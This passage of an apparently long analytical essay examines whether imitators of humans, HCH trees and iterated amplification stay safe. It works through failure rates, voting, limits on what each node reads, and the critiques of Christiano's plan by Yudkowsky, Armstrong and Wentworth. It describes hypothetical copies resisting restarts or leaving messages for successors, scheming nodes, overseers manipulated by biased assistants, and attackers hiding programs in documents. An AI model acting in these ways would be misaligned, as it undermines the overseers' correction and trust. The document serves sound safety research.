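There was no comparison crew without a delay, and people who have done a job for three months have less to ask anyway. Still, the calls did not return to their old level when the delay ended. Like mission control, an operator whose imitators ask fewer and fewer questions can't tell from this alone whether they have learned the job or lost the habit of asking.

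Even a demonstrator with time to answer cannot read everything that led up to the question. Wei Dai raised this in the *Just Imitate Humans?* thread, and Michael Cohen replied that the humans could review the last 100 or so actions and look up the message that started the project. An imitator trained on their answers learns to act like someone who has read only that much. Cohen agreed with Wei Dai that it would resemble a person who has amnesia between steps but can keep notes. Wei Dai thought such a person would be a worse programmer. Cohen pointed out that a single action could be a large chunk of a program, but he gave up the idea that these imitators could learn new skills from a textbook.

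The amnesia also changes the copy's comparison system under the guarantee, from an adjuster who has handled the whole claim to one who opens a half-finished file, reads the last hundred entries and decides. She might approve a payment that she would have refused if she had remembered the claimant's first version of events.

### A century of work every year

If the company recorded its adjuster for two years, then after one week a copy running at 100 times her speed will have more experience than the recordings contain. After 20 weeks it will have worked longer than a forty-year career. From then on, it has to predict how the adjuster would behave with more experience than almost anyone has ever had, and nobody can check that prediction against a real person.

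Hanson expects older, more experienced emulations to lie less, commit fewer crimes and be more conscientious, which would be good for the company. But he also expects their minds to become less flexible as they adapt to particular conditions, so that within a few centuries of experience they can no longer compete with younger ones and have to retire. At 100 times human speed, a few centuries of experience take a few years. Both predictions extrapolate from human ageing far beyond a human lifetime. A faithful imitator would try to reproduce whatever such a long career would do to the adjuster, even if its own policy is frozen and does not age.

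Copies may also spend most of that time with little outside contact. The closest human evidence comes from people in isolation and covers months, not centuries. In *Social interactions in isolated, confined, and extreme environments*, Cantisani, Schmutz and colleagues (2026) followed a crew of about a dozen through ten months at an Antarctic station. Loneliness and conflict increased, while cohesion and the crew's ratings of their own performance declined. Suspicious thoughts increased too, though the evidence was less consistent. Crew members reported more suspicion and conflict when they had spent more time near one another, so company did not seem to help.

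*Human social isolation and stress*, a systematic review, also finds that outcomes generally worsen as isolation lengthens. People who spent two to five months in Antarctica in summer did much better than those who stayed ten to twelve months, including the winter, although the season may explain part of the difference. In one experiment, merely expecting to stay 20 days instead of four made people more likely to report anxiety and stress. *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission* describes Mars-500, which confined six men for 520 days. Even that corresponds to little more than five days of running a fast copy.

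These studies are small, and a copy in an office program does not suffer from cold, darkness or cramped quarters. Imitators may also cope better than emulated brains. Cohen's recorded household would take turns at the keyboard, so he expected its imitators to act well rested at work even if nobody simulated their leisure time. That is plausible for a history that looks like an ordinary day at the keyboard, but less so for one that contains 10,000 working days in a row and no holidays, family news or new colleagues. The evidence does not show how much the adjuster's copies would change, but it gives the company no grounds for assuming they would stay the same.

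Hanson suggests that emulations could learn about their own futures by watching older copies in the same jobs. The company could use this idea as a test by running one copy several years ahead of the rest and comparing it with a fresh copy in the same staged situations. The company would notice if the older copy had become bitter or careless, but not if its rate of harmful acts had risen from one in a million to ten in a million.

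### Restarting copies from a saved state

The company could instead prevent its copies from growing old. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes how an operator could save an emulation's state, let each copy work for a short period and then replace it with a fresh copy from that state. No copy would last long enough for experience to change its values. The operator could also test the saved state exhaustively in staged situations, and the results would still apply months later because every new copy would start from that state.

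If the company restarts each copy after every day of the copy's own time, it will restart each one 100 times per calendar day, for a total of 100,000 restarts across the workforce. No copy then works for more than a day of its own time between restarts. This makes a failure rate estimated from single days much more relevant, but it does not reduce that rate, so the company should still expect 0.1 harmful acts per calendar day.

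The main drawback is that the copies forget what they learn. Hanson expects short-lived copies to be two or three times cheaper than permanent ones but to miss the chance to learn from their tasks. Shulman thinks restarting could make emulations several times as productive at jobs that take less than an hour, because every copy could start fresh and at its best. For longer jobs, he suggests letting one copy learn what it needs and then saving its state again. An adjuster's copy could study a complicated claim for a week and become the starting point for others that each handle part of it, but the earlier tests would not cover this new state. Passing notes from one copy to the next takes less effort, but notes can carry errors and odd ideas along with the facts, so drift can return.

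Forgetting also helps attackers, because a restarted copy treats every threat as the first, while an adjuster who has received one strange threat will be warier of the next. If a manipulative message works on a fresh copy one time in 1,000, someone who could send it after every restart would succeed about 100 times a day. The company would need a defence that outlasts the copies, such as a filter that blocks a message as soon as one copy reports it. Restarting also removes the differences that copies acquire from separate experiences, so the copies are more likely to fail together.

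How copies feel about being deleted depends on the demonstrator. Shulman expects emulations that care mainly about themselves to prefer escape, so the method suits only people who would accept being replaced. He cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. A faithful imitator of someone in the second group would have a reason to resist every restart, but only a day to plan unless it could leave messages for its successors. Storing old copies instead of deleting them might weaken that motive. Hanson thinks it would be practical to save an archive copy of an emulation every five minutes of its own time, which would also let investigators examine a copy as it was just before it did harm.

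Shulman points out that a government could use the same method to staff its army, police and bureaucracy with copies whose loyalties never change. These copies could protect a liberal constitution indefinitely or maintain a permanent tyranny. Human officials who serve a tyrant sometimes change their minds after years of seeing the results, but a copy that restarts every day would see at most one day of those results.

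## How a tree of imitators is meant to stay safe

Copies that restart every day can finish a long task only if something carries the work from one copy to the next. A tree does this with questions and answers. Each imitator works briefly on one question, passes parts of it to others and stops once it has replied, so none runs long enough to age or spend years alone. Supporters hope that a large enough tree could solve problems far too hard for any one person, even though each imitator does only what a sensible person would do in a short sitting.

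### Who asks whom

Paul Christiano defined the ideal version in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a 2016 post that he republished in 2018. In it, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine too. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano thought this definition had plenty of problems, but he knew of no better way to specify "a human's enlightened judgment".

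The chain of copies can end if Hugh answers the questions he can manage and splits the others into smaller ones. If he passes on every question unchanged, nobody does any work. Ought, a research organisation that ran experiments on such schemes, adds a budget of calls in its review *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. Each node divides its budget among its sub-questions.

Without such a limit, HCH may have more than one solution. One reader imagined an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. If every copy gave that answer, each would behave as the definition requires. Christiano agreed that such solutions could exist and that somebody would have to rule them out. The running example's tree avoids this problem because its depth is fixed. Its bottom nodes answer alone, and all the nodes above build on their answers.

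Ought gives each worker 15 minutes and a page showing the question, any sub-questions the worker has asked and the answers received. One of its examples is the question of what 351 × 5,019 is. A small tree of workers who can only do easy sums might handle it like this:

1. The top node splits the problem into 300 × 5,019, 50 × 5,019 and 1 × 5,019, and sends each part to a different node.
2. The node with 300 × 5,019 asks another node for 3 × 5,019. It receives 15,057, adds two zeros and replies 1,505,700.
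3. The node with 50 × 5,019 asks for 5 × 5,019, receives 25,095 and replies 250,950. The node with 1 × 5,019 replies 5,019.
4. The top node adds the three replies and answers 1,761,669.

The two workers at the bottom never see the full question, 351 × 5,019. If one of them replies 15,507 instead of 15,057, the final answer is 45,000 too high, and no node is likely to notice because none sees enough of the working.

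If every node were a perfect imitator, the tree would be as safe as HCH, but not necessarily as safe as Hugh. HCH is an arrangement of real people that has never existed. Imitation errors also add up over the tree's 1,111 nodes, much as they do over 1,000 separate copies.

### Weak and strong HCH

In the original design, a node can ask another node only one question, and the node that answers is gone after it replies. Christiano later described a more flexible version called strong HCH, and the original became known as weak HCH. He then began to use plain "HCH" for the strong version, so a claim about HCH may refer to either.

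In strong HCH, a node can ask follow-up questions of nodes it has already consulted. Messages can also contain pointers, which are labels for data or other nodes. A node can pass on a pointer without looking at what it stands for. According to Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, nodes in strong HCH can also talk to each other directly and share an external memory.

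Pointers matter because a node can read only a limited amount in 15 minutes. In Ought's example, a worker couldn't be shown a whole list of a million items to sort, but could receive a pointer to the list and decide how to divide it. Zhu expects shared memory to help with tasks that require a lot of accumulated knowledge. If Hugh knows no calculus, a weak tree would struggle to design a rocket, because each new copy would also start without knowing any. In a strong tree, copies could write down what they had worked out so that others could use it.

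A reader asked Christiano what a tree of ten levels could do if each person had one day and could ask ten questions. Such a tree has about 1.1 billion nodes, or about 4.4 million years of work at 250 days a year. Christiano guessed that with pointers it could roughly "go from no calculus to general relativity", though he added that most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that one day is not enough even to become fluent in calculus.

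The extra power of strong HCH makes the tree harder to check. In weak HCH, a node's history is just one question and a few replies, and the operator can test many of these histories. In strong HCH, two nodes can have a long conversation, and a note in shared memory can influence distant nodes. The bias that Ashery and colleagues found in groups of language models grew through repeated encounters, which weak HCH does not allow.

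### Training one model to stand in for the tree

A full tree costs too much to run for every question, since even the running example needs 1,111 nodes. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), proposed training a model in stages, using solutions to easier problems to build up a training signal for harder ones. When the training uses imitation, the procedure works like this:

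1. Train a model to answer questions as Hugh would on his own.
2. Amplify it by letting Hugh answer harder questions with help from ten copies of the model.
3. Distil the result by training a new model to predict the answers that Hugh and the ten copies produce together.
4. Give Hugh ten copies of the new model and repeat.

If every imitation were perfect, the first model would replace one node, the second a tree of 11, the third a tree of 111 and the fourth all 1,111. Each training answer would still need only Hugh's work and ten calls to the latest model. In each round, the demonstrator is Hugh together with his assistants, so a guarantee for one imitator applies only relative to that group.

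The alternative is to train the model on approval. Suppose the insurance company wants a recommendation on a claim for a burnt-out warehouse. Imitative amplification trains the model to write what the adjuster would write after consulting ten assistants, while approval-based amplification trains it to write whatever she would rate most highly after consulting them. Christiano defined idealized versions of both in *Humans Consulting HCH*. His intuition was that training on approval could probably get the most out of the underlying learning method, and that imitation probably could not.

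A model trained on approval can find a better recommendation than the adjuster and her assistants would have written, but it may also find a worse one that fools them. Unlike an imitator, it can tolerate occasional human mistakes. If ratings run from 0 to 1 and the adjuster's rating goes wrong 1% of the time, those errors raise a terrible recommendation's average rating by at most 0.01. A perfect imitator of someone who gives a terrible recommendation 1% of the time will also give one 1% of the time.

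Christiano's own plan did not rely on imitation alone. Zhu describes imitation mainly as a way to get each new model started, and reinforcement learning as the source of most of the assurance. During reinforcement learning, the amplified group rates the new model, asks it to justify its actions and sometimes inspects its reasoning in depth. The new model is meant to be stronger than its predecessor but weaker than the group of assistants inspecting it. Theorems about imitators do not cover any safety this provides, because it does not come from the model's resemblance to a human.

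### The inductive argument

The argument that this procedure stays safe works like mathematical induction. If a property holds at the start and each step preserves it, it holds after any number of steps. The property is usually corrigibility. A corrigible agent is honest with the people it serves, volunteers useful information, follows their instructions and helps them notice and correct mistakes, including its own.

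The argument needs five premises:

1. **Start.** The first model is corrigible on every question that it will receive.
2. **Added capability.** A group of copies can solve problems that its members cannot solve alone, because people can break hard problems into easier ones.
3. **Safe amplification.** If every member is corrigible, so is the group, and the way it divides the work does not amount to a search for harmful plans.
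4. **Safe distillation.** The new model keeps the group's corrigibility and does not acquire dangerous habits of its own during training.
5. **Repetition.** Any loss of safety in a round is small enough to repair before the next, so each new model is again a sound starting point.

For an imitator, the first premise depends on the accuracy of the training and on the demonstrator, Hugh, who has to be "suitably prudent and wise", in Christiano's words. The second premise isn't about safety, but if it is false the tree isn't worth building. Christiano did not claim to have established the third. He wrote that a group of corrigible individuals "need not behave corrigibly", so the third premise could still be false even if every node were perfect.

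Zhu explains that the argument uses corrigibility instead of good values because, if each assistant passes its understanding of what the operator wants to another, the hundredth may have a badly distorted version. Christiano hopes that corrigibility resists such distortion, because an agent that worries about being unhelpful will look for ways it might be going wrong and become more careful. He also expects corrigibility to be simple enough for a model to learn. He accepts that either intuition could be wrong, in which case he would be far more pessimistic about the whole plan.

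*Humans Consulting HCH* also identifies a conflict between the premises. The more guarded Hugh is, the more likely the system is to reflect his interests, but the less it can do. An adjuster who refuses to consider any argument she can't immediately follow will be hard to manipulate, but a tree of her copies will not be able to do much more than she can alone.

### One mistake among 1,111 nodes

Suppose that each node in the running tree gives a wrong answer 1% of the time, that nodes err independently and that a single error spoils the final answer. The chance that the tree is right is

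0.99^1,111 ≈ 0.0014%

or about one in 70,000. This is a harsh assumption, because a good node will sometimes notice that a reply makes no sense. Still, an employee who is right 99% of the time would seem excellent in an ordinary office, and a tree of such employees could be nearly useless.

The usual remedy is to put three copies at each node and take a majority vote. If each copy errs with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

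3p² − 2p³

At p = 1%, this is about 0.03%. The tree now needs 3,333 workers and is right about 72% of the time. With five copies at each node, it is right about 99% of the time.

These gains depend on the copies erring independently. If the three copies always err together, their vote is wrong 1% of the time, like a single copy, and the tree's chance of being right falls back to 0.0014%. The beta-factor model used earlier for the 1,000 adjusters covers the cases in between. Here, a common cause affects all the copies at one node, while different nodes still err independently.

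| Share of each copy's errors that come from a common cause | Tree is right with one copy per node | With three | With five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001% | 72% | 99% |
| 1% | 0.001% | 65% | 89% |
| 10% | 0.001% | 25% | 33% |
| All | 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.001% |

With a 10% common share, adding copies cannot raise the tree's chance above 33%. The common share is probably large, because copies at the same node face the same question, and Fortuna and Bertalanič found that one model's answers to the same question share most of their error. A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, illustrates voting with three instances of one language model separately assessing the same patient's symptoms. If the case misleads the model, all three would probably make the same mistake.

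Voting can work very well in favourable conditions. *Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks*, a personal research note, describes MAKER, a system that completed a million steps without an error by taking votes among independent samples from a language model. But a program could verify those steps exactly, which isn't possible for a recommendation about a warehouse fire.

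Something also has to compare the answers. A program can count votes when the answers are numbers. If the answers are three differently worded letters, an imitator would have to judge which agree, and it would make mistakes too. If it picks the wrong side 1% of the time, the result is wrong about 1.03% of the time, slightly more often than with a single copy and no vote.

The same arithmetic applies to deliberate harm. If each node does a day's work, the one-in-a-million daily rate gives the running tree about a 0.11% chance of at least one harmful act. The ten-level tree that Christiano and his reader discussed would contain about 1,100 harmful acts. One node can do a lot of damage if the nodes above it accept a false reply and base the final answer on it.

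### Letting copies vote on what to do

In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge "to watch the world burn", which is almost the same rate as in the running example. He hopes that a group of his copies could reduce this to one day in a billion. Reliability amplification is his name for the general problem of combining agents that usually behave well into a group that does so more dependably.

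His basic method uses three copies. They talk for a while, and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it finds acceptable, and the system chooses at random among the proposals with the most votes. The method fails if two of the three copies are malicious. If each copy independently turns malicious with a small probability ε, the chance of this is about 3ε². The chance of a single malicious copy is much higher, about 3ε, so the method's safety depends mainly on how often that copy's proposal wins.

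Call that chance r. The group's failure rate is then roughly

3εr + 3ε²

If the two honest copies can't tell a good proposal from a bad one, r is one in three and the failure rate stays at about ε. To cut the failure rate from one in a million to one in a billion, the honest copies must let a malicious proposal win no more than about once in 3,000 cases. Even at one in a billion, the ten-level tree would have about a 67% chance of at least one node failing.

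This is harder than correcting an ordinary calculation because good answers can differ. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks among all 100 at random. If copies with good answers cannot recognize each other's answers as good, voting cannot reduce the failure rate below 1%.

When a task has several steps, voting can also leave the group dependent on one copy. Three adjusters might each have a sound plan for investigating the warehouse fire, and their first vote would choose the first step of one plan. Only the copy that wrote that plan may understand how to continue. Christiano proposes that the copies write a common plan before they act, so that any of them could continue it. The time they spend on discussion and criticism leaves less for the work.

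The method also assumes that the copies are about equally capable. Two honest people can't reliably outvote a malicious superintelligence, because it could persuade them. Copies of one imitator meet this condition better than most groups do.

Voting has to recover more reliability than amplification loses. Combining Hugh with ten assistants makes a failure up to 11 times as likely. If voting reduces a failure rate of ε to 3ε², a round of voting followed by amplification gives 33ε², which is less than ε only if ε is below about 3%. If voting only halves the rate, the group would need at least four rounds of voting for each round of amplification. Each round of voting would take time from the work and use up some of the capability that amplification adds.

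### Limiting what each node reads

Voting among copies of Hugh does not protect the tree from an argument that would persuade any copy to sabotage it, because all the voters would be persuaded. Christiano calls such an input an attack. Security amplification means combining agents into a group that is harder to attack than its members. Christiano's main idea is to make sure no node reads the whole attack.

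Suppose an imitator fails whenever it reads a certain three-word phrase. In an ordinary tree, an attacker could put the phrase in the question at the top. Under a method called meta-execution, no node would see that question in full. One node might learn only that it has a sentence, with one pointer to the first word and another to a list of the remaining words. It could ask other nodes about each part and combine their answers. Together, the nodes would work out what the sentence means without any of them reading the phrase.

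The attacker would then have to make some node write the phrase in a question to another node. Christiano suggests that nodes could vary their wording at random, making it hard to force any particular unusual phrase. He also expects this approach to help against a misleading argument, because different nodes could check whether each step follows from the one before. An argument might still get through if every step, and every summary of the steps, seemed convincing to the node that read it.

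Christiano also sketched a mathematical version of the idea. Imagine a well-meaning person generating questions at random, and let μ(Q) be the chance of getting question Q. The complexity of the question is

k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

so a question that the person would rarely come up with is more complex. Security amplification should work if the simplest attack on one human is more complex than the simplest questions that the tree has to ask. The tree would break any attack into pieces too simple to be attacks themselves.

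For this to work, sub-questions have to be simpler than the questions they come from. Christiano assumes that half of the time the person thinks of a question by choosing another question at random and then picking one of its sub-questions. If each question has N sub-questions, a sub-question Q′ that could come from several larger questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on has a probability of at least

μ(Q′) ≥ [μ(Q₁) + μ(Q₂) + …] / 2N

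The sub-question is therefore simpler than the original as long as nobody who sees it could guess the original with a probability above 1/(2N). With ten sub-questions, the limit is one in 20, so each sub-question must leave out at least 4.3 bits of information about the original. "When did this happen?" is well within the limit because it could come from thousands of larger questions, while a sub-question that repeats nearly the whole original exceeds it.

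Christiano thought people could test directly whether the simplest questions are safe. Ten people who each write a question every 30 seconds produce about 2 million a year. If they deliberately looked for attacks, he expected them to find one at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as they would by choosing questions at random, so a search equivalent to 100 million random questions seemed feasible. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million questions would contain no attack, and quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. He did not know where in between the danger would begin.

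A search that finds no attacks would be encouraging but not conclusive. An attack that turns up on average once in 100 million random questions has a 37% chance of not appearing in a search of 100 million. The search also has to use the imitator that will run in the tree, because training could give it weaknesses that Hugh lacks. Still, this approach has an advantage over the earlier ways of scaling imitators, because the company could record its adjuster's answers to a great many short questions, whereas it can't record her with a century of experience.

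### What the tree loses when its nodes read less

Some abilities are lost when a task is split into pieces. A translator may have learned through long practice to translate French sentences into English without being able to explain how. If every node sees only part of the sentence, the translation gets worse. Christiano expects that after enough rounds of limiting what nodes read, the tree will have no knowledge of French and will suggest consulting a dictionary. He describes the result as an impoverished overseer, able to respond only to the billion or so most common questions.

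Such a tree could still be useful if these simple answers can be combined into any kind of reasoning. Christiano calls a reasoner with this property universal. Universality in the computer scientist's sense is fairly easy to achieve, because nodes with pointers can imitate any computer program step by step. The tree could therefore run a good method of thinking if somebody supplied one, but it also has to find good methods by itself.

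Zhu offers a rough argument that ordinary people could do this given enough time. Suppose someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's Last Theorem in 2,000 years, and that every drop of 20 IQ points makes progress 100 times slower. Someone with an IQ of 120 would then need 2 billion years. If each node works for one day, a tree with ten questions at each node would need a depth of 12 to do that much work. The argument assumes, and would have to establish, that slower thinkers eventually reach the same results and that over a trillion separate days of thinking are as good as 2 billion years of continuous thought.

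### A tree that knows what its parts know

Christiano later gave universality a second meaning, related to safety. In this sense, a tree is universal if it is better informed than any simpler computation it examines. For example, if the simpler computation designs a computer with a hidden weakness that an attacker could exploit, the tree must know about it. He thinks the safety of repeated amplification largely depends on whether HCH has this property.

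To define "better informed", he compares two sets of estimates from the point of view of an observer. Let E be the observer's own expectation, E₁ the tree's and E₂ that of the computation. The tree's estimates dominate if, for any quantity X and almost any fact Φ about the two sets of estimates,

E[X | Φ] = E[E₁(X) | Φ]

Whatever the observer learns about the two sets of estimates, they would still use the tree's. Suppose the tree puts the chance that the warehouse claim is fraudulent at 2% and the computation puts it at 40%. An observer who knows both figures would also put the chance at 2%, because they believe the tree's estimate already reflects all the useful information in the computation.

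This would protect the distillation step. A new model planning to deceive its overseers would have to know something they did not, such as which payment was fraudulent. If the tree knew everything useful the model knew, it would recognize the plan. The same condition could apply to processes inside the tree. In a very large group, ideas that are good at getting repeated may spread from node to node and, in effect, pursue aims of their own. Christiano wants the tree to understand whatever such a process exploits.

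The condition is very demanding. Suppose an automatic search finds a program that identifies fraud extremely well, but nobody understands how it works. Its success would give an observer good reason to trust its judgements. The tree must therefore work out everything that the program's hidden rules imply about a claim, even though no copy of Hugh can explain those rules.

The definition also protects only against failures that the observer would expect. The computation could still beat the tree by luck, with a guess that looks foolish but happens to be right. Christiano considered this acceptable because removing every known reason to expect a disaster would be real progress. He also called the definition preliminary and expected to replace it.

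It also conflicts with security amplification. If Hugh can recognize a fraudulent invoice only by looking at the whole page, and no node is allowed to see a whole page, the tree lacks knowledge that Hugh has and cannot be universal from his point of view. It might still be universal from the point of view of someone without his experience. Christiano thought this would probably be good enough. But Wei Dai's worry about deferring to a less informed observer seems reasonable, because the missing knowledge may be what someone needs to see the danger.

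## Testing whether safe parts make a safe whole

The inductive argument for the tree assumes that a group of corrigible copies is corrigible too. Voting and limits on what each node reads guard against failing nodes, but they may not help if every node does its job well and the tree still does something none of them would have chosen. Yudkowsky made this point in his 2018 critique of Christiano's plan.

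### A bureaucracy in which nobody sees the whole

Yudkowsky borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle. A man who speaks only English sits in a room and follows written rules for handling slips of paper with Chinese characters on them. If the rules are good enough, people outside can hold a conversation in Chinese with the room, although the man understands none of it. Yudkowsky added that if somebody asks the room what it wants for dinner, the man can't express his own taste.

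A Turing machine is a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape by fixed rules and can run any program. If thousands of kind, honest people each operated one small part of such a machine, their moral values would have no more influence on what the program does than their taste in food. Even if they were allowed to break the rules whenever they saw fit, they couldn't use this freedom well, because they wouldn't know what any symbol contributes to the program's plans.

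Applied to the tree, the argument runs as follows:

1. An agent's good intentions guide only the choices whose consequences it understands.
2. In a large tree of short-lived workers, no worker may understand the reasoning of the whole.
3. If the tree then achieves something that no worker understands, the workers are in effect carrying out a program.
4. Their good intentions do not constrain that program, so its safety needs a separate argument.

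Yudkowsky illustrated the third step with copies of a person who knows only arithmetic, can learn algebra within a day, and stops existing when the day is over. He asked how a tree of such workers could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks.

Training a network is like walking downhill in fog. The network has perhaps a million adjustable numbers, and each setting of them produces some amount of error, which corresponds to altitude. The slope underfoot shows which way is down, and the curvature, or how quickly the slope changes, shows how far one can safely step. For a single adjustable number, the curvature is one figure, but for a million, the full table of curvatures, called the Hessian, has a trillion entries. Hessian-free optimization avoids writing out this table by measuring how the slope changes along one chosen direction at a time, which takes little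 more computation than measuring the slope. It uses a series of these measurements to work out a good step.

Acceleration is a good metaphor for simple curvature, but Yudkowsky knew of no metaphor that would let people without calculus use the Hessian-free method in an engineering design, and he doubted that they would invent one. He compared the workers to "an immortal dog" trained to operate a Turing machine.

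He had no such objection to a civilization of long-lived copies of Christiano, who could learn calculus and understand what they were building. But Christiano's training method needs many recorded examples, and nobody could collect enough if each one took a month. Short sessions make a node easy to record and test but limit what it can understand.

### Keeping harmful optimization out

Christiano replied that harm comes from specific optimization pressures, where something searches for results that do well by a standard other than what people want. He planned to start with agents that do no such searching, combine them without adding any, and repeat the process. He was not relying on a general rule that good parts make a good whole, and he did not think a system becomes harmful merely because nobody sees all of it.

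The tree that multiplied 351 by 5,019 partly supports him. The worker who calculated 3 × 5,019 did not know what the answer was for, yet the tree was harmless because long multiplication does not search for anything. But if the insurance company's tree generates thousands of plans for cutting costs and keeps the one with the highest projected savings, that plan may cheat claimants in a way that none of the workers noticed, even if they are all honest. Christiano conceded that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimization, and that his scheme would then have made no progress on the original problem.

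A reader later objected that such pressure always exists, since even human employees pursue aims of their own. Christiano answered that removing the pressure was his goal and that he did not claim to have done it. He listed three places it might come from:

- People in the tree may deliberately run powerful searches to keep up with competitors, without being able to align them.
- Ideas that spread easily may crowd out ideas that are true.
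- The imitated person may sometimes start to scheme, either at random or in particular situations.

The chance of scheming is part of the demonstrator's failure rate. The other pressures could arise even in a tree of people who never scheme.

Yudkowsky's argument refutes the claim that aligned parts are enough to make a safe whole. To show that a powerful tree would be dangerous, he also needs the premise that short tasks cannot add up to important results unless the workers run a search they do not understand. Christiano needs nearly the opposite premise, that enough hard thinking can be split into steps people can follow and that combining those steps does not introduce a harmful search. He saw this as a disagreement about the nature of the work and hoped that experiments on simple tasks would settle it. Until they do, the burden of proof falls on whoever claims that a tree is safe, because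 even flawless imitators could still form an unsafe tree if Christiano's premise is false.

### Running an attacker's program

Christiano also offered prizes in 2018 for criticisms of his plan. One entrant pointed out that a tree able to answer general questions can probably run any program. One pointer could represent a Turing machine's tape and another the current position on it, while nodes answered questions such as which symbol to write next. The design doesn't require every tree to have this ability, but the entrant thought it would be hard to build a useful one without it.

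Experience with software supports this. Gwern Branwen's *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* lists systems that can run any program, including some that seem to have nothing to do with computing, and warns that attackers exploit such systems. The entrant's example was return-oriented programming, in which an attacker makes a computer run fragments of its existing code in a harmful order, without adding any new code.

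A fraudster could try something similar on the claims tree by attaching a long document that hides a program in a table of plausible rules. Each node would read one row and answer honestly, and together they would produce whatever letter the program specified. Christiano's limits on reading would work as intended, since no node would see anything that could corrupt it.

William Saunders, who discussed the objection with the entrant, suggested that one might accept this ability and hope that harmful inputs are hard to find or seldom work. But a node that saw the whole document might recognize the program, which nodes that each see one row could not do. Limiting how much each node sees would then protect individual nodes but make the tree as a whole less safe.

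An adjuster with pencil and paper can also run any program, but she doesn't run every program that a stranger sends her. The danger is running one without noticing. A tree could assign a node to inspect each document first, but that node would have to read enough of the document to be open to attack itself. A small tree is somewhat protected by how few steps it can carry out. At one step per node, the example tree carries out 1,111 steps per answer and the ten-level tree about 1.1 billion, which would take an ordinary processor roughly a second. This protection disappears if the nodes may use a computer, as any real adjuster does.

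### Judging a task without its context

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, doubted that amplification could "preserve alignment" even in principle. In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), he argued that nearly every system is aligned only for certain tasks and at certain levels of power. A spam filter serves its users as long as it cannot influence who sends or receives messages. Let T be the tasks that one model performs and P the courses of action open to it. Armstrong agreed that some procedure could probably guarantee this:

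if the old model is aligned on T using P, the new model is aligned on T using P

But amplification is supposed to produce a model that takes on larger tasks and has more options, and the guarantee does not cover those. The adjuster's record of deciding single claims does not show how she would set an insurer's policy on floods for a whole country.

A node also needs context to judge even a small task. Armstrong imagined an AI driving a virtuous person to an important meeting when a pigeon is in the road. Whether the AI may run over the pigeon depends on whether it is a common bird in an overcrowded city or the last male passenger pigeon. If the tree gives every node the full context, the tasks are no longer small. If the top node specifies every trade-off in advance, it has to solve a problem that Armstrong considered as hard as building a fully safe AI.

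In the comments, Wei Dai regretted that Ajeya Cotra's article explaining Christiano's plan did not mention corrigibility, which he considered central to the plan. He thought corrigibility might be easier for a model to learn than people's values, though he allowed that this advantage might be illusory. A corrigible node could report that it lacks context and leave the decision to someone else. But it would first have to suspect that the missing context mattered, and an ordinary-looking pigeon would give it no reason to.

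Armstrong worried more about the person at the top. She cannot read everything, so she depends on assistants to summarize the facts and predict the results of each option. They could steer her towards almost any decision without lying, just by choosing their words. A shared bias would be enough to cause this, even if they did not conspire. If the adjuster distrusts a certain garage, all ten copies will mention its old disputes, and the copy that reads their reports will find them convincing because it shares their distrust.

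He also described how a well-meaning demonstrator could teach a model to manipulate. Someone working with modest assistants might fear that later, more powerful versions of the system would make bad decisions. She might consider it her duty to ask her assistants for arguments that would steer those versions, and to try the arguments on herself. The next model would learn manipulation from her sessions. A test of how accurately it imitated her would not reveal the problem, because the imitation would be faithful.

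A commenter who worked with Ought thought one advantage of the tree was that it divides its work into tasks people can read, so investigators could trace a bad decision to the question where the error occurred. Distillation would remove much of this advantage by replacing the written exchanges with a single model.

### Choosing the best of many answers

Optimization can enter a system of imitators even if nobody trains them on a reward. In one of Armstrong's examples, a person asks several assistants, each with a different random seed, for a plan and stops as soon as she likes one. Distillation then produces a model that quickly finds plans she will accept. Every model in the process is an imitator, but her choice of which plans to keep acts as a reward.

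The strength of this pressure is easy to calculate. Suppose a node draws n independent answers from an imitator and keeps the one with the highest score. Let u be the share of the imitator's answers that score lower than a given answer, so u runs from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The chance that all n answers rank below u is uⁿ. Keeping the best therefore makes an answer of rank u

n × u^(n−1)

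times as likely as before. The KL divergence of the selected answers from the imitator's usual ones is the average logarithm of this ratio. Among selected answers, log u averages −1/n, so

D = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

If some answers tie, the divergence is smaller. For 1,000 answers, D is at most 5.9 nats (units of KL divergence computed with natural logarithms).

Choosing the best of n sampled answers can make any given answer at most n times as likely. With n = 1,000, a harmful answer that the imitator gives one time in a million would be chosen about one time in 1,000 if the judge always scored it highest. If the judge always recognized harm and ranked it last, the node would pick a harmful answer only when all 1,000 were harmful. Selection can therefore make the system much safer or much more dangerous, depending on how the judge ranks harmful answers.

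The divergence by itself gives far less protection than the limit of n. A policy that does something harmful with probability q, where the imitator would do it with probability p, can have a divergence as low as

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

With p at one in a million, this allows the following:

| Answers drawn | Divergence from choosing the best | Greatest chance of harm from choosing the best | Greatest chance of harm under any policy with that divergence |
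|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 nats | 1 in 100,000 | 13% |
| 100 | 3.6 nats | 1 in 10,000 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats | 1 in 1,000 | 48% |
| 1 million | 12.8 nats | 63% | 94% |

A system can therefore stay within 5.9 nats of a safe person and still have a 50% chance of causing a disaster. An operator needs to know in what ways the system diverges from the person, as well as by how much.

A tree can also select answers without anyone intending it. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher who criticised this family of proposals in 2022, imagined a node far down the tree that ignores its question and replies, with a gripping argument, that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. The nodes above are honest and want to help, so they pass the message on.

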